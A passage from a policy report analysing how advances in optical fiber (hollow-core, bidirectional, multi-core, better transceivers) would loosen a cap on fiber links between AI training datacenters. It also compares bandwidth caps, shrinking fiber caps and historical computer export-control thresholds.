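Light also travels faster in hollow-core fiber, taking about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer instead of the 4.9 it takes in solid-core fiber. A cap on the number of fibers doesn't restrict delay, so this helps developers however strict the cap is. According to Franco's *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*, the shorter delay extends the practical distance between linked datacenters from about 60 kilometers to about 90. For a training run that exchanges gradients every six seconds, saving 1.6 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometers hardly matters. It would matter more for ways of splitting a model that need many exchanges within each training step.

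### Both directions on one strand

Operators normally use a separate strand for each direction because glass scatters a little light backward. On a shared strand, some of the strong outgoing signal would return to its sender and interfere with the weak incoming signal on the same wavelength. Hollow-core fiber scatters about 10,000 times less light backward, according to Saber and Jiang.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues from University College London, Microsoft and several other organizations sent data in both directions at once over a 60-kilometer strand of hollow-core fiber, using the same wavelengths each way. The rates were 423.7 terabits per second one way and 426.5 the other, or 396.9 and 399.9 with real error-correcting codes. The signals filled 42.5 terahertz across five bands, from the O-band to the L-band.

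The team repeated some measurements with traffic in only one direction to check how much the two directions disturbed each other. Two-way use lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 0.32 decibels on average, or about 7 percent. The team used laboratory-built amplifiers for two of the bands, filled most of the spectrum with noise in place of data, and recorded the signals to decode afterward. The results are good evidence that two-way traffic works over a short distance, but the equipment is still far from a commercial system.

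In each direction, the hollow strand carried about as much as a single glass strand can. NICT had already sent 450 terabits per second one way through ordinary fiber under London. NICT's *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) describes reaching 430 terabits per second in another standard glass fiber, partly by sending several modes through one core at the shortest wavelengths. So the hollow strand's advantage in this test came almost entirely from carrying traffic in the second direction.

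A cap on fiber pairs relies on each strand carrying traffic one way. Ten solid-core pairs have ten strands for each direction. If the owner replaces them with ten hollow-core pairs, all 20 strands can carry a full load both ways, giving the link the capacity of 20 pairs with one-way strands. The owner could also argue that a single two-way strand is not a pair, so the cap doesn't apply to it. Counting strands instead of pairs would settle that argument but still allow the doubling.

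Counting each direction separately would solve both problems, because a two-way strand would count as two. But the owner can make a one-way strand two-way later by changing its equipment, so it is safer to count every hollow-core strand as two from the day of installation.

Two-way traffic may be harder in installed cables. Where a hollow strand meets ordinary fiber, about 3.5 percent of the light reflects back unless the joint has a special coating or adapter. Saber and Jiang warn that these reflections may become a practical limit and that researchers have not studied them enough. Ordinary amplifiers also work in only one direction, so a long two-way strand would probably need two amplifiers at each site and devices to separate the directions, which an inspector could look for.

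*When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) models networks that combine glass and hollow-core links. In the model, using two-way hollow-core strands on 40 to 60 percent of the links let a network carry up to 70 percent more traffic, with half as many hollow-core strands as a one-way upgrade would need.

### 206.5 kilometers without an amplifier along the way

In June 2026 the Chinese fiber maker YOFC announced a test with China Telecom and the equipment maker Dekoli on a commercial cable. According to TrendForce (2026), they sent 51.3 terabits per second over a single 206.5-kilometer span, carrying up to 1.2 terabits per second on each wavelength. They used only erbium amplifiers and placed none between the two ends.

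Ordinary glass would make this very difficult because, at typical losses, less than 0.01 percent of the light would remain after 206.5 kilometers. At 0.1 decibels per kilometer, nearly 1 percent would remain, over a hundred times as much. The team could also send about 2.2 watts into the fiber, as Franco reports, and set the power and data rate of each wavelength separately to work around the frequencies that gas absorbs.

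TrendForce calls the cable the longest commercial hollow-core cable across a border. It is probably the 110-kilometer cable between Dongguan, Shenzhen and Hong Kong described in GMT8 Press' *China Telecom releases the first cross-border air-core optical fiber* (2025). The team may therefore have joined two strands end to end to make the longer span. This wouldn't weaken the result much, since the light still traveled the full distance through installed cable.

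The total is between the 38.4 terabits per second that the best equipment sends through the C-band of a glass fiber and the 76.8 it sends through the C-band and L-band together. The lack of amplifier sites matters more to a regulator, because an inspector could examine only the cable and the equipment in the buildings at each end of a link like this.

### Carbon dioxide and the L-band

The air inside a hollow core contains traces of carbon dioxide, which absorbs light in many narrow frequency bands, mostly in the L-band. Each of these absorption lines is about a gigahertz wide, but a wavelength of data is much wider and can contain several. The strongest lines add about 0.5 decibels of loss per kilometer, so only about 1/100,000 of the light at those frequencies remains after 100 kilometers. An amplifier can't correct this uneven loss, because it boosts the whole wavelength equally.

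In the UCL study *On the Impact of Gas-Line Absorption* (August 2026), Gan, Sillekens and colleagues simulated sending 294 wavelengths of light over 1,000 kilometers. They varied the distance between amplifiers, the power of the light and the amount of carbon dioxide. The gas made little difference in the C-band. In the L-band, it limited capacity to 40.2 terabits per second even with 10 watts of light. Removing all of the gas raised capacity by about half, to 59.1 terabits per second.

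That comparison is between two hollow fibers, and the gain over glass is smaller. In the same study, a glass fiber with an amplifier every 100 kilometers carried 48.1 terabits per second in the L-band, more than the hollow fiber with the gas left in. The hollow fiber without gas carried 23 percent more than the glass one. With an amplifier every 25 kilometers, the glass fiber carried 56.7 terabits per second, nearly as much as the hollow fiber without gas. On a long route, hollow-core fiber may therefore be more useful to the owner for reducing the number of amplifiers than for raising capacity. Gan and colleagues estimate that it could cut the number of amplifiers by a factor of up to 3.3.

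Carbon dioxide is difficult to remove from a long cable. Flushing a fiber with nitrogen works, but it takes so long that it suits only short sections, and gas from the surrounding air can gradually get back in. Transmitters can compensate for some of the absorption by reshaping the signal in advance. Until manufacturers can supply long cables that stay free of carbon dioxide, a forecast for hollow-core fiber should discount the L-band.

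### Capacity at 1,000 kilometers

The 60-kilometer record is a poor guide to the capacity of a long hollow-core link. *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) compares glass and hollow-core fiber on the same simulated route, with 12 spans of 80 kilometers and 9.6 terahertz of spectrum across the C-band and L-band. The glass fiber carried 91.5 terabits per second. The hollow-core fiber carried 120.5 terabits per second at the same launch power, 32 percent more, and 135.3 at the best launch power, 48 percent more.

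The amplifiers need about 2.4 times as much electricity to reach the higher figure. At that power, nearly all the distortion came from 20 meters of ordinary glass fiber at each amplifier site. But removing those pieces would have added only about 1 percent to capacity, because transceiver noise, gas and interference from stray light in other modes were already close to setting the limit. The simulation assumes ideal error correction, so the ratio between the two fibers' capacities is more reliable than either total.

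Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (November 2026) reported that China Telecom, YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE had sent 64 terabits per second in each direction over 1,007 kilometers. Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) reported that both directions shared a single fiber and that the transmission ran in real time on standard equipment. Each wavelength carried 800 gigabits per second, so there were 80 in each direction. If each took the usual 150 gigahertz, they filled 12 terahertz, the width of super C and super L together.

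In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a glass fiber carried 67.5 terabits per second over the same spectrum and distance, slightly more than the hollow fiber carried in each direction. The hollow fiber's advantage in the trial therefore came from carrying traffic in both directions, as in the 60-kilometer test. China Telecom's technicians claim double the capacity of the best solid fiber, which is consistent with this comparison.

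The table shows what two strands of each type could carry at this distance. The last column doubles the hollow-core figures, which assumes that two-way traffic causes no further loss in the simulated cases.

| Fiber and source | Spectrum (THz) | One strand, one direction (Tb/s) | Two strands, each way (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, simulated (Jiang and colleagues) | about 12 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Hollow, trial (Xinhua) | about 12 | 64 | 128 |
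| Glass, simulated (Saber and Jiang) | 9.6 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Hollow, same power (Saber and Jiang) | 9.6 | 120.5 | 241 |
| Hollow, best power (Saber and Jiang) | 9.6 | 135.3 | 271 |

Two hollow strands therefore carry about 1.9 times as much as two glass ones with equipment like that in the trial, and 2.6 to 3 times as much in Saber and Jiang's model. For an AI model a hundred times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, exchanging gradients once over the simulated glass pair in the first row would take 9.6 seconds, longer than a 6.2-second training step. Over two hollow strands like the one in the trial, it would take 5.1 seconds, so the cap would no longer slow the run.

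Transmission distance has grown quickly. In 2024 China Mobile sent a total of 128 terabits per second across both directions of one 20-kilometer strand, according to Gizmochina (2024). The November 2026 trial carried the same total 50 times as far. The 2024 cable lost 0.6 decibels per kilometer after installation, while Franco reports that YOFC's commercially produced fiber now loses less than 0.1.

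### Who has installed it

Microsoft has made the largest public commitment to hollow-core fiber. In 2022 it bought Lumenisity, a hollow-core company that grew out of the University of Southampton. In 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced plans to add 15,000 kilometers of the fiber over the next 24 months. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* (2026) reports that Microsoft had tested only 1,200 kilometers. Nadella's figure may count the length of individual strands instead of routes, in which case 15,000 kilometers of fiber would be enough for about 310 kilometers of 48-strand cable.

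Microsoft uses hollow-core fiber in some regions of its Azure cloud. The fiber is meant to link datacenters and regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*, and a fiber cap would cover such routes. Colin Wallace, who manages network engineering at Azure, confirmed in Data Centre & Network News' *Huber+Suhner expands Microsoft Azure fibre collaboration* that the links carry live traffic.

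Production is growing. In September 2025 Microsoft arranged for the glass makers Corning and Heraeus to manufacture its fiber. The Swiss company Huber+Suhner builds the strands into cables and makes the connectors, and it plans to expand production of both. It is also working with Microsoft on cables that hold more strands.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has developed its own hollow-core fiber and wants more than suppliers can provide, according to Franco. AWS attributes the shortage to the difficulty and cost of manufacturing. Xinhua counts more than ten commercial and pilot projects in China and elsewhere that use the technology from the November trial.

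Some early links use little of the fiber's capacity. The Hong Kong operator HKT opened a hollow-core route between datacenters at 3.2 terabits per second, about a sixteenth of what YOFC and its partners sent over 206.5 kilometers. The analyst firm CRU Group expects wide adoption to take years because of cost, limited production and an immature supply chain (Kendall, 2026, *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*).

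Little public information is available about what the cable costs, as Saber and Jiang note, so it is hard to estimate how much more an owner would pay. A fiber cap would make a high price easier to justify, as it would for multi-core fiber. While supply remained short, the cap would also favor AI companies that already make or order their own hollow-core fiber.

### New cable, then quieter upgrades

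Hollow-core fiber, like multi-core fiber, requires installing a new cable, which is harder to hide than swapping transceivers. Ducts and trucks limit each length of cable to about 2 to 5 kilometers, according to Saber and Jiang. A 1,000-kilometer route therefore has 200 to 500 places where crews must join the strands, using tools and training that most crews don't yet have. A permit system would normally reveal this work long before the link carried traffic.

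An inspector could also check which type of fiber the owner installed. Light takes about a third less time to cross a hollow strand than a glass one of the same length. The reflectometers technicians use to find faults would also show very weak scattering along a hollow strand and strong reflections where it meets ordinary fiber.

Upgrades made after installation would be harder to detect. The owner of a one-way hollow-core strand could add traffic in the other direction, and on a route without amplifier sites, all the new equipment would be inside the two end buildings. Adding another band would be just as hard to detect. A regulator reviewing a new hollow-core cable should therefore assume that the owner will eventually use it in both directions and across every band for which amplifiers are likely to become available.

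## How fast a fiber cap on a 10-gigawatt training network would loosen

A fiber pair can carry about 10 terabits per second with early coherent equipment, nearly 100 with the best equipment on sale, and almost 400 in the 12-core experiment. The effect of those differences on a fiber cap depends on how much traffic a training run needs. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, designed a network of 23 datacenters that would train a single model using 10 gigawatts of power. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that about 120 fiber pairs between neighboring sites would be enough.

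### Epoch AI's design

Few places in the United States could supply 10 gigawatts to one campus, but some gas power plants have spare capacity because they run mainly at times of peak demand. Epoch AI picked 23 of these plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a datacenter near each one. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the datacenters.

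The model would have 72 trillion parameters, nearly 180 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The sites would use data parallelism and average their gradients around the ring after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient is about 1,150 terabits.

Epoch AI allowed 100 days for about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step. It wanted the exchange to add no more than 5 percent to each step, which is 240 milliseconds. Light needs 24 of those milliseconds to travel around the ring, leaving 216 to send the data:

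1.15 Pb ÷ 0.216 s = 5.3 Pb/s each way

Epoch AI rounded this up to 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA. It assumed that each pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second:

64 × 0.8 = 51.2 Tb/s per pair

6,000 ÷ 51.2 = 117 pairs, or about 120

That count probably depends on the L-band, although Epoch AI doesn't mention it. Pluggable 800G modules need both the C-band and the L-band to reach 51.2 terabits per second. With the C-band alone, each pair would carry half as much, and the network would need 235 pairs.

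The network would cost about $410 million. Burying the cable costs $53,000 per kilometer and 120 pairs of fiber add only $6,700 per kilometer, for a total of about $290 million. Switches add another $120 million. The datacenters would cost about $90 billion and the servers $150 billion.

The true cost would be higher, because Epoch AI's cost table has no entry for transceivers. Each link needs 7,500 wavelengths with a transceiver at both ends, so the 23 links in the ring need 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. Epoch AI's allowance for amplifiers, at most $4.8 million, also looks too low. With an amplifier site every 80 kilometers, the ring would need about 14,400 amplifiers, so the allowance is at most $333 each. But even a network costing several billion dollars would add only a few percent to the cost of the project.

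One more fiber pair costs about $57 per kilometer, so the owner has little reason to economize on fiber unless there is a cap.

### What determines the 6 petabits per second

The 5 percent target matters most, and it is a choice. With 60 pairs instead of 120, training would take about 8 percent longer than if the exchange took no time. With 12 pairs it would take 40 percent longer, and with one pair nearly six times as long. A cap slightly below 120 pairs would therefore barely slow the run.

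Even these delays may be overestimates. Epoch AI assumed that the chips wait during the whole exchange, which it calls pessimistic. In practice, a site can start sending the gradient for some layers while it is still computing others. If the exchange overlapped completely with the computation, 0.24 petabits per second would be enough, and five fiber pairs could carry that.

The number of fiber pairs needed also depends on the model's design. This model uses only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. A model with 4 trillion parameters that used all of them for every token would need about the same computation but only seven fiber pairs. Sending one byte per parameter instead of two would halve the traffic for either model.

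The least certain assumption is the batch size, the amount of data the model processes in each step. Epoch AI used 1.1 billion tokens, a figure it extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. The largest batch for the DeepSeek v3 model was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. Light needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, which is more than 5 percent of the step, so no number of fibers could meet the target.

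The number of sites makes little difference, because each link in the ring carries about one gradient per step however many sites there are. The servers wouldn't be a bottleneck, because even those at the smallest site could send and receive 44 petabits per second.

### Pairs needed with other equipment

The table shows how many fiber pairs it would take to carry 6 petabits per second with different equipment and fiber. *Research on Survivability Strategies of Virtual Network* (2020) gives 9.6 terabits as the peak for 100G wavelengths, and the other figures come from the products and experiments described above.

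| Equipment or fiber | Status | Capacity per pair, each way (Tb/s) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100G wavelengths, C-band | older equipment | 9.6 | 625 |
| 400G pluggable, C-band | on sale | 25.6 | 235 |
| 1.6T embedded, C-band | on sale | 38.4 | 157 |
| 800G pluggable, C-band and L-band (Epoch AI) | on sale | 51.2 | 118 |
| 1.6T embedded, C-band and L-band | on sale | 76.8 | 79 |
| 1.6T embedded, super C and super L | on sale | about 96 | 63 |
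| Hollow-core strands, two-way | trial over 1,007 km | 128 | 47 |
| Glass fiber, four bands | laboratory, 1,040 km | 133 | 46 |
| 12-core fiber | experiment over 1,017 km | 389 | 16 |

The last three capacities are upper bounds on what an owner could install soon. The figures for equipment on sale are more realistic. At least one working network is already close to Epoch AI's assumption. The Fast Mode's *China Mobile Hunan Cooperates with Huawei to Build the First 400G All-Optical Transport Network* reports up to 48 terabits per second on one fiber.

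Better equipment alone therefore cuts the number of fiber pairs needed from 625 to 63, using the same kind of fiber. The links in Epoch AI's ring average about 210 kilometers, well within the distance that 1.6-terabit wavelengths have covered in trials. Some links would be much shorter. By Epoch AI's coordinates, two of the plants in Georgia are about 300 meters apart, so a regulator would have to decide whether their datacenters count as one site or two.

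### Growth rates and doubling times

If capacity grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to double is:

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)**

If capacity per fiber grows 15 percent a year, it doubles about every five years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.15 ≈ 5). The total bandwidth possible under a fixed cap on the number of fibers grows at the same rate, as long as the owner keeps installing the best equipment.

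Published growth rates differ widely, mainly because they cover different periods. *The coming capacity crunch* (2009) reported that capacity per fiber had grown 100-fold every ten years over the previous two decades. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) put growth over the latest decade at tenfold. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier period includes the internet boom of the late 1990s, when commercial systems doubled their capacity every year for about five years, according to Winzer's review of the field.

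*Introducing the 6th Generation of Optical Networking*, a 2023 paper from the optical component maker Lumentum, puts growth in capacity per fiber at nearly 20 percent a year in the coherent era. The paper also lists a rise from 8 to 50 terabits per second since 2011, which works out to 16 or 17 percent a year.

| Period | Growth in capacity per fiber | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
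| Late 1990s (Winzer) | doubled yearly | 100% | 1 |
| About 1989 to 2009 (*The coming capacity crunch*) | 100-fold per decade | 58% | 1.5 |
| About 2002 to 2012 (*Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks*) | tenfold | 26% | 3 |
| 2011 to 2023 (Lumentum) | "nearly 20%" a year | 20% | 3.8 |
| Illustration | none | 15% | 5 |

Growth has slowed in every period since the boom. The potential capacity of the Southern Cross cable doubled every 2.6 years up to 2016, a rate between those in the second and third rows. Laboratory records have grown at a similar pace over a longer time. *Roadmap on optical communications* (Agrell, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) lists records of one terabit per second over 150 kilometers in 1996 and 380 terabits per second over 50 kilometers in 2024, both through a single core. The data rate therefore doubled every 3.3 years, though the later record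 covered a shorter distance. The paper also reports that progress in data rate multiplied by distance has slowed in the last 10 to 20 years.

Extrapolating from a boom can go badly wrong. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American bandwidth in the 1990s, quotes the writer George Gilder's prediction that the total bandwidth of communications systems would triple every year for 25 years, which would have multiplied it more than 800 billion times.

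### The best estimate for 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Winzer wrote in Optics & Photonics News that modern systems carried about 100 wavelengths of up to 200 gigabits per second each, spaced 50 gigahertz apart. The C-band has room for 96 wavelengths at that spacing, for a total of up to 19.2 terabits per second. The best equipment in 2026 sends 38.4 terabits per second through the same band, or about 96 terabits per second using the super C and super L bands together.

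An owner who started with the C-band alone and then installed everything commercially available would therefore have increased each fiber's capacity fivefold in 11 years. The best estimate for the whole period is thus growth of about 16 percent a year, or a doubling every 4.7 years. The Fast Mode's *Optical Networking in 2024* supports the end point with a figure of nearly 100 terabits per second for the latest transceivers using both widened bands.

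But a factor of 2.5 in that fivefold gain came from wider spectrum, which wasn't steady growth, and only a factor of two came from better transceivers. With the spectrum held fixed, capacity grew by 6.5 percent a year and took all 11 years to double. Even that rate may be too high, because Optical Connections (2016), a trade magazine, describes a Cisco system that already fitted 24 terabits per second into the C-band. From that starting point, the gain is only 1.6-fold.

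Owners who already used both the C-band and the L-band also gained less. According to Winzer's review, commercial systems in 2016 could carry up to 70 terabits per second across the two bands. Today's 96 terabits per second is less than 40 percent more.

A regulator who looked only at the speed of a single wavelength would overestimate how fast a cap loosens. That speed rose eightfold between 2015 and 2026, doubling every 3.7 years, but the C-band now holds only 24 of the fastest wavelengths instead of 96. As a result, transceivers alone doubled the capacity of each fiber over that period.

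### When the owner replaces old equipment in the first year

A growth rate leaves out headroom, which an owner can use up at once, before any new product comes out.

New equipment can greatly increase the capacity of existing fiber. IEEE ComSoc's *NeoPhotonics demonstrates 90 km 400ZR transmission in 75 GHz DWDM channels* (2020) describes an upgrade for links between datacenters from 32 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second each to 64 of 400. New transceivers and multiplexers would raise the same fiber's capacity eightfold, from 3.2 to 25.6 terabits per second. Long routes often lag further behind in adopting faster equipment. Yu and Yang (2024), in *White Paper on 800G C+L Super-Large-Capacity Optical Transport Technology*, written for the equipment maker ZTE, report that 800G made up 16.6 percent of the ports shipped for links between datacenters in 2023, but only 0.2 percent of those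 for national backbones.

Suppose a regulator wants to hold each link in Epoch AI's ring to a tenth of the design's bandwidth, or about 600 terabits per second. The links currently use 400G modules in the C-band, at 25.6 terabits per second per pair, so the regulator allows 23 pairs:

23 × 25.6 = 589 Tb/s

In the first year the owner replaces the transceivers and amplifiers with the best on sale, at 96 terabits per second per pair:

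23 × 96 = 2,208 Tb/s

After that, capacity grows by 6.5 percent a year, the rate at which transceivers improved from 2015 to 2026. The table compares this with what the regulator would have predicted from the growth rate alone. The delays are for Epoch AI's model and apply if the chips wait during each exchange.

| Years after the cap | Growth alone (Tb/s) | Added training time | With replacement in the first year (Tb/s) | Added training time |
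|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 589 | 41% | 589 | 41% |
| 1 | 627 | 39% | 2,208 | 11% |
| 5 | 807 | 30% | 2,841 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,106 | 22% | 3,892 | 7% |

The replacement adds more capacity in one year than steady growth would in twenty. The jump would be even larger if the fibers started with older equipment. At 9.6 terabits per second per pair, the regulator would have allowed 62 pairs, and the same replacement would raise their total capacity to 5,952 terabits per second, almost the full bandwidth of Epoch AI's design.

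The regulator could avoid this jump by assuming from the start that every pair has the best equipment on sale. At 96 terabits per second per pair, a limit of 600 terabits per second allows six pairs instead of 23. The cap would then loosen only as new products appeared. It would loosen slowly, because transceivers can only roughly double capacity on links of this length before reaching the physical limit.

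If the cap counted strands and allowed replacement, new four-core cable would bring another jump, multiplying traffic by about four. Combined with ten years of growth at 6.5 percent a year, that is a 7.5-fold increase, equivalent to a doubling every 3.4 years. Over a decade, the rules on replacing equipment and cable would therefore matter more to the cap than how fast transceivers improve.

### Changes in how much traffic training needs

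A cap can also loosen or tighten even if the fiber stays the same, because the traffic a training run needs depends on the model and the training method.

Epoch AI's assumptions imply a rough rule for larger models. If C is the total computation in a run of fixed length, both the number of parameters and the amount of training data grow with √C. The best batch size grows with the square root of the data, or C^¼, so the number of steps also grows with C^¼ and each step gets shorter. The sites then have to send a larger gradient in less time:

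**bandwidth ∝ C^½ × C^¼ = C^¾**

A run with ten times the computation of Epoch AI's would need about 5.6 times the bandwidth, or 34 petabits per second. That would take more than 650 fiber pairs at 51.2 terabits per second each. A run with a tenth of the computation of Epoch AI's would need about 1.1 petabits per second, or 21 pairs.

Whether a cap loosens therefore depends on what the regulator wants it to stop. As equipment improves, the cap gets weaker for a model of a fixed size, but it can get stricter for the largest models of the day. If the largest runs used ten times as much computation every three years (an illustrative rate), their bandwidth needs would double every 1.2 years, which is faster than capacity per fiber has grown since the late 1990s.

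Training methods that need less communication would also loosen the cap. If a new method needed a tenth of the traffic, 12 fiber pairs would serve as well as 120 do now. Better fiber equipment would take about 16 years to have the same effect at the last decade's overall rate of improvement, and 37 years at the rate for transceivers alone. A new method could spread much faster because it needs no construction or new hardware on the route.

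It is hard to say how likely this is for the largest models. Epoch AI calls low-bandwidth training an active area of research, but thinks training over the ordinary internet is unlikely to produce a leading model. Its own design leaves out low-bandwidth methods. Scher and Thiergart set their illustrative limit more cautiously, assuming a 10,000-fold reduction in average traffic.

Epoch AI notes that developers are also using more of their computation to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Both are easier to spread across sites than the pretraining run Epoch AI analyzed, which it chose as the hardest case. It warns that a new advance could reverse this trend and favor single large sites again. A regulator would therefore need to review the cap whenever training methods changed, even if the fibers and transceivers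 stayed the same.

### Microsoft's network between its Fairwater sites

Microsoft has already built a network for the purpose Epoch AI described. In November 2025 it announced that its new AI datacenter in Atlanta was working with another in Wisconsin, both part of a family of sites called Fairwater. The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that it spread the work over several regions because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft designed the network to support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which would be larger than the model in Epoch AI's design.

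Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports that the company added over 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in a year. The other announcement describes some of the fiber as newly built and some as acquired years earlier and repurposed, so some of the "new" miles may be new only to this network. Neither announcement gives the number of fiber pairs on any route or the bandwidth between any two sites.

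A fiber mile normally means one mile of one strand, so a mile of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 fiber miles. Microsoft almost certainly means strands, since 120,000 miles of cable would be more than twice the length of the US interstate highway system. Epoch AI's ring, with 240 strands over 4,800 kilometers, has about 716,000 fiber miles, or about six times Microsoft's total.

The total doesn't reveal how many pairs join any two sites. If all 120,000 fiber miles were on one 800-mile route, roughly the distance between the two Fairwater sites by cable, the route would have 150 strands, or 75 pairs. If Microsoft spread them evenly over 10,000 miles of routes, each route would have six pairs:

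| Length of routes (miles) | Strands per route | Pairs | Capacity each way at 51.2 Tb/s per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 150 | 75 | 3.8 Pb/s |
| 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.3 Pb/s |

Epoch AI's training run would take about 7 percent longer than without the exchange if the links had 75 fiber pairs, and nearly 80 percent longer if they had six. Networks with either number of pairs per link could have the same number of fiber miles.

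Fiber miles also leave out the age and type of the fiber. *Growth in the "New Economy"* noted that the potential capacity of American networks in the 1990s depended on the generation of the fiber as well as the amount. To apply a cap to a network like Microsoft's, a regulator would need to know the number of strands on each route, the number of cores in each strand, and the bands the amplifiers support.

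## Tying the limit to bandwidth: three ways and their precedents

A regulator could tie a limit on links to the bandwidth that fibers can carry, so that the limit doesn't loosen as equipment improves. A bandwidth cap would limit bits per second, regardless of the number of fibers. A shrinking fiber cap would limit the number of fibers and lower that number each year to offset better equipment. A capacity schedule would assign each type of fiber a set number of bits per second and limit the total. Governments have used similar rules for computers, fishing boats and nuclear missiles, with mixed results.

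The goal in each example below is to limit a link to 1 petabit per second in each direction. At that bandwidth, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take about a quarter longer to train than if exchanges between datacenters were instant, assuming the chips sit idle during each exchange.

### A cap in bits per second

A bandwidth cap permits the same amount of traffic even as each fiber's capacity rises. To carry 1 petabit per second, an owner needs about 20 fiber pairs if each pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, or about 10 if each carries 96.

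But a fixed cap becomes more restrictive as ordinary commercial traffic grows. Suppose two sites exchange 100 terabits per second of backups, customers' files and other data unrelated to training. If that traffic grows 35 percent a year, as demand on the Southern Cross cable did in 2011, it will reach the cap in less than eight years. The owner would then have a good commercial reason to ask for a higher limit, and the extra bandwidth could also be used for training.

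American export controls on computers came under this kind of pressure. The United States requires a license to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the machines can help design weapons. In the 1990s it measured their power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the level above which an exporter needed a license:

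| Year | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| 2000 (announced in August) | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditors counted seven revisions since 1993, most of them in the two years before the report. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justified one increase by citing "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". New desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, so if the thresholds had stayed at their 1996 levels, an American company would have needed a license to sell one to the Chinese military.

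The increase in 2002 had weaker grounds. It began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The president's report to Congress then predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors and nearly 190,000 MTOPS of performance would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies as producers, but when GAO contacted them, only one was making such a server. Commerce Department officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

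The law required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect on national security. In August 2002, five months after the new threshold took effect, GAO reported that the president's justification covered only foreign supply, and did so inadequately. GAO (2006) found that the president's next report also fell short of the legal requirements. The reporting requirement therefore did little to slow the increases.

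The unit also went out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short calculations that cheap processors did well, which overstated those processors' scientific power by up to a factor of two. The replacement, weighted teraflops, counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second. It multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. A vector machine with a peak of 1 teraflop therefore scores 0.9, above the new threshold of 0.75, while an ordinary cluster with a peak of 2 teraflops scores 0.6 and needs no license.

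Officials had also considered counting processors, or including the bandwidth between them in the formula. They rejected these options because the terms were hard to define or the calculation would have needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

The increases continued under the new unit. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes one that the president reported to Congress in February 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* describes another from June 2016.

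Bits per second should remain a useful measure for longer than MTOPS, since a bit doesn't change as equipment improves. The rule would still have to specify whether it counts error-correction bits, which add more than a quarter to the traffic of a typical 100-gigabit wavelength. Training methods that need less traffic would weaken a bandwidth cap just as they would a fiber cap.

The pressure to raise a bandwidth cap might be weaker than the pressure to raise the export threshold for computers. The export threshold applied to any computer that crossed it, whereas a bandwidth cap would apply only between AI datacenters, and most commercial links would be exempt. Export controls were meant to preserve a lead over other countries, which makes little sense for a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere. A limit on training is meant to prevent runs above a certain size, and that reason still holds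 when traffic grows. But the few companies under the cap would be large and would gain a lot from a higher one.

The statute or treaty should therefore state the numerical limit and the kind of training run it is meant to slow. A regulator could review the limit every two or three years and raise it only if the higher limit would still slow such a run. Under a treaty, no party should be able to raise its own limit. The United States made the 2002 increase without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. State Department officials told GAO that this could make later agreements harder to reach.

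Fibers already in service could remain in use. If a link exceeded the cap, its owner would remove transceivers until it complied. Like a fiber cap, a bandwidth cap should cover traffic sent through a third site. Limits on single computers left a similar gap, because buyers could link several smaller machines. The State Department thought this made the controls ineffective, although a Defense Department analysis found that linked machines were less capable than a single powerful one.

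### A fiber cap that shrinks each year

A regulator who prefers to count strands could reduce the number as capacity per fiber grows. If B is the bandwidth the regulator wants to allow, c is the capacity of one pair today and g is the expected growth per year, then after t years:

**pairs allowed = B ÷ [c × (1 + g)ᵗ]**

If the limit is 1 petabit per second and each fiber pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, the cap starts at about 20 pairs (1,000 ÷ 51.2 = 19.5). If capacity per pair grows 15 percent a year, each pair carries 103 terabits per second after five years, and the cap falls to about 10 pairs.

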